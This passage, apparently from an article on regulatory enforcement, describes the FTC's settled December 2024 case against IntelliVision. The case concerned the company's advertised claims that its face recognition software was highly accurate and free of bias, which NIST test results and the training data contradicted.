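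In December 2024, the agency brought a case against IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software for home security products and other uses. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and was free of gender and racial bias. According to the complaint, NIST's tests showed that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 most accurate and that their error rates varied by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also claimed it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the complaint, the training images were of about 100,000 people.

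Like Workado, IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. If they are correct, the company's advertising contradicted subgroup results from public tests available at the time. Its marketing made strong claims about both accuracy and fairness. A claim of "no bias" can lack context as much as "98 percent" does if the seller doesn't name the groups, the kind of error and the threshold.

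Andrew Ferguson, one of the agency's commissioners at the time, supported the case but declined to treat equal error rates as the only definition of an unbiased system. He thought a company that advertises its system as unbiased without defining the term must accept the consequences of that ambiguity. The settlement forbids IntelliVision to misrepresent its software's accuracy or how its performance compares across sexes, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires the company to support claims about effectiveness with competent and reliable testing.
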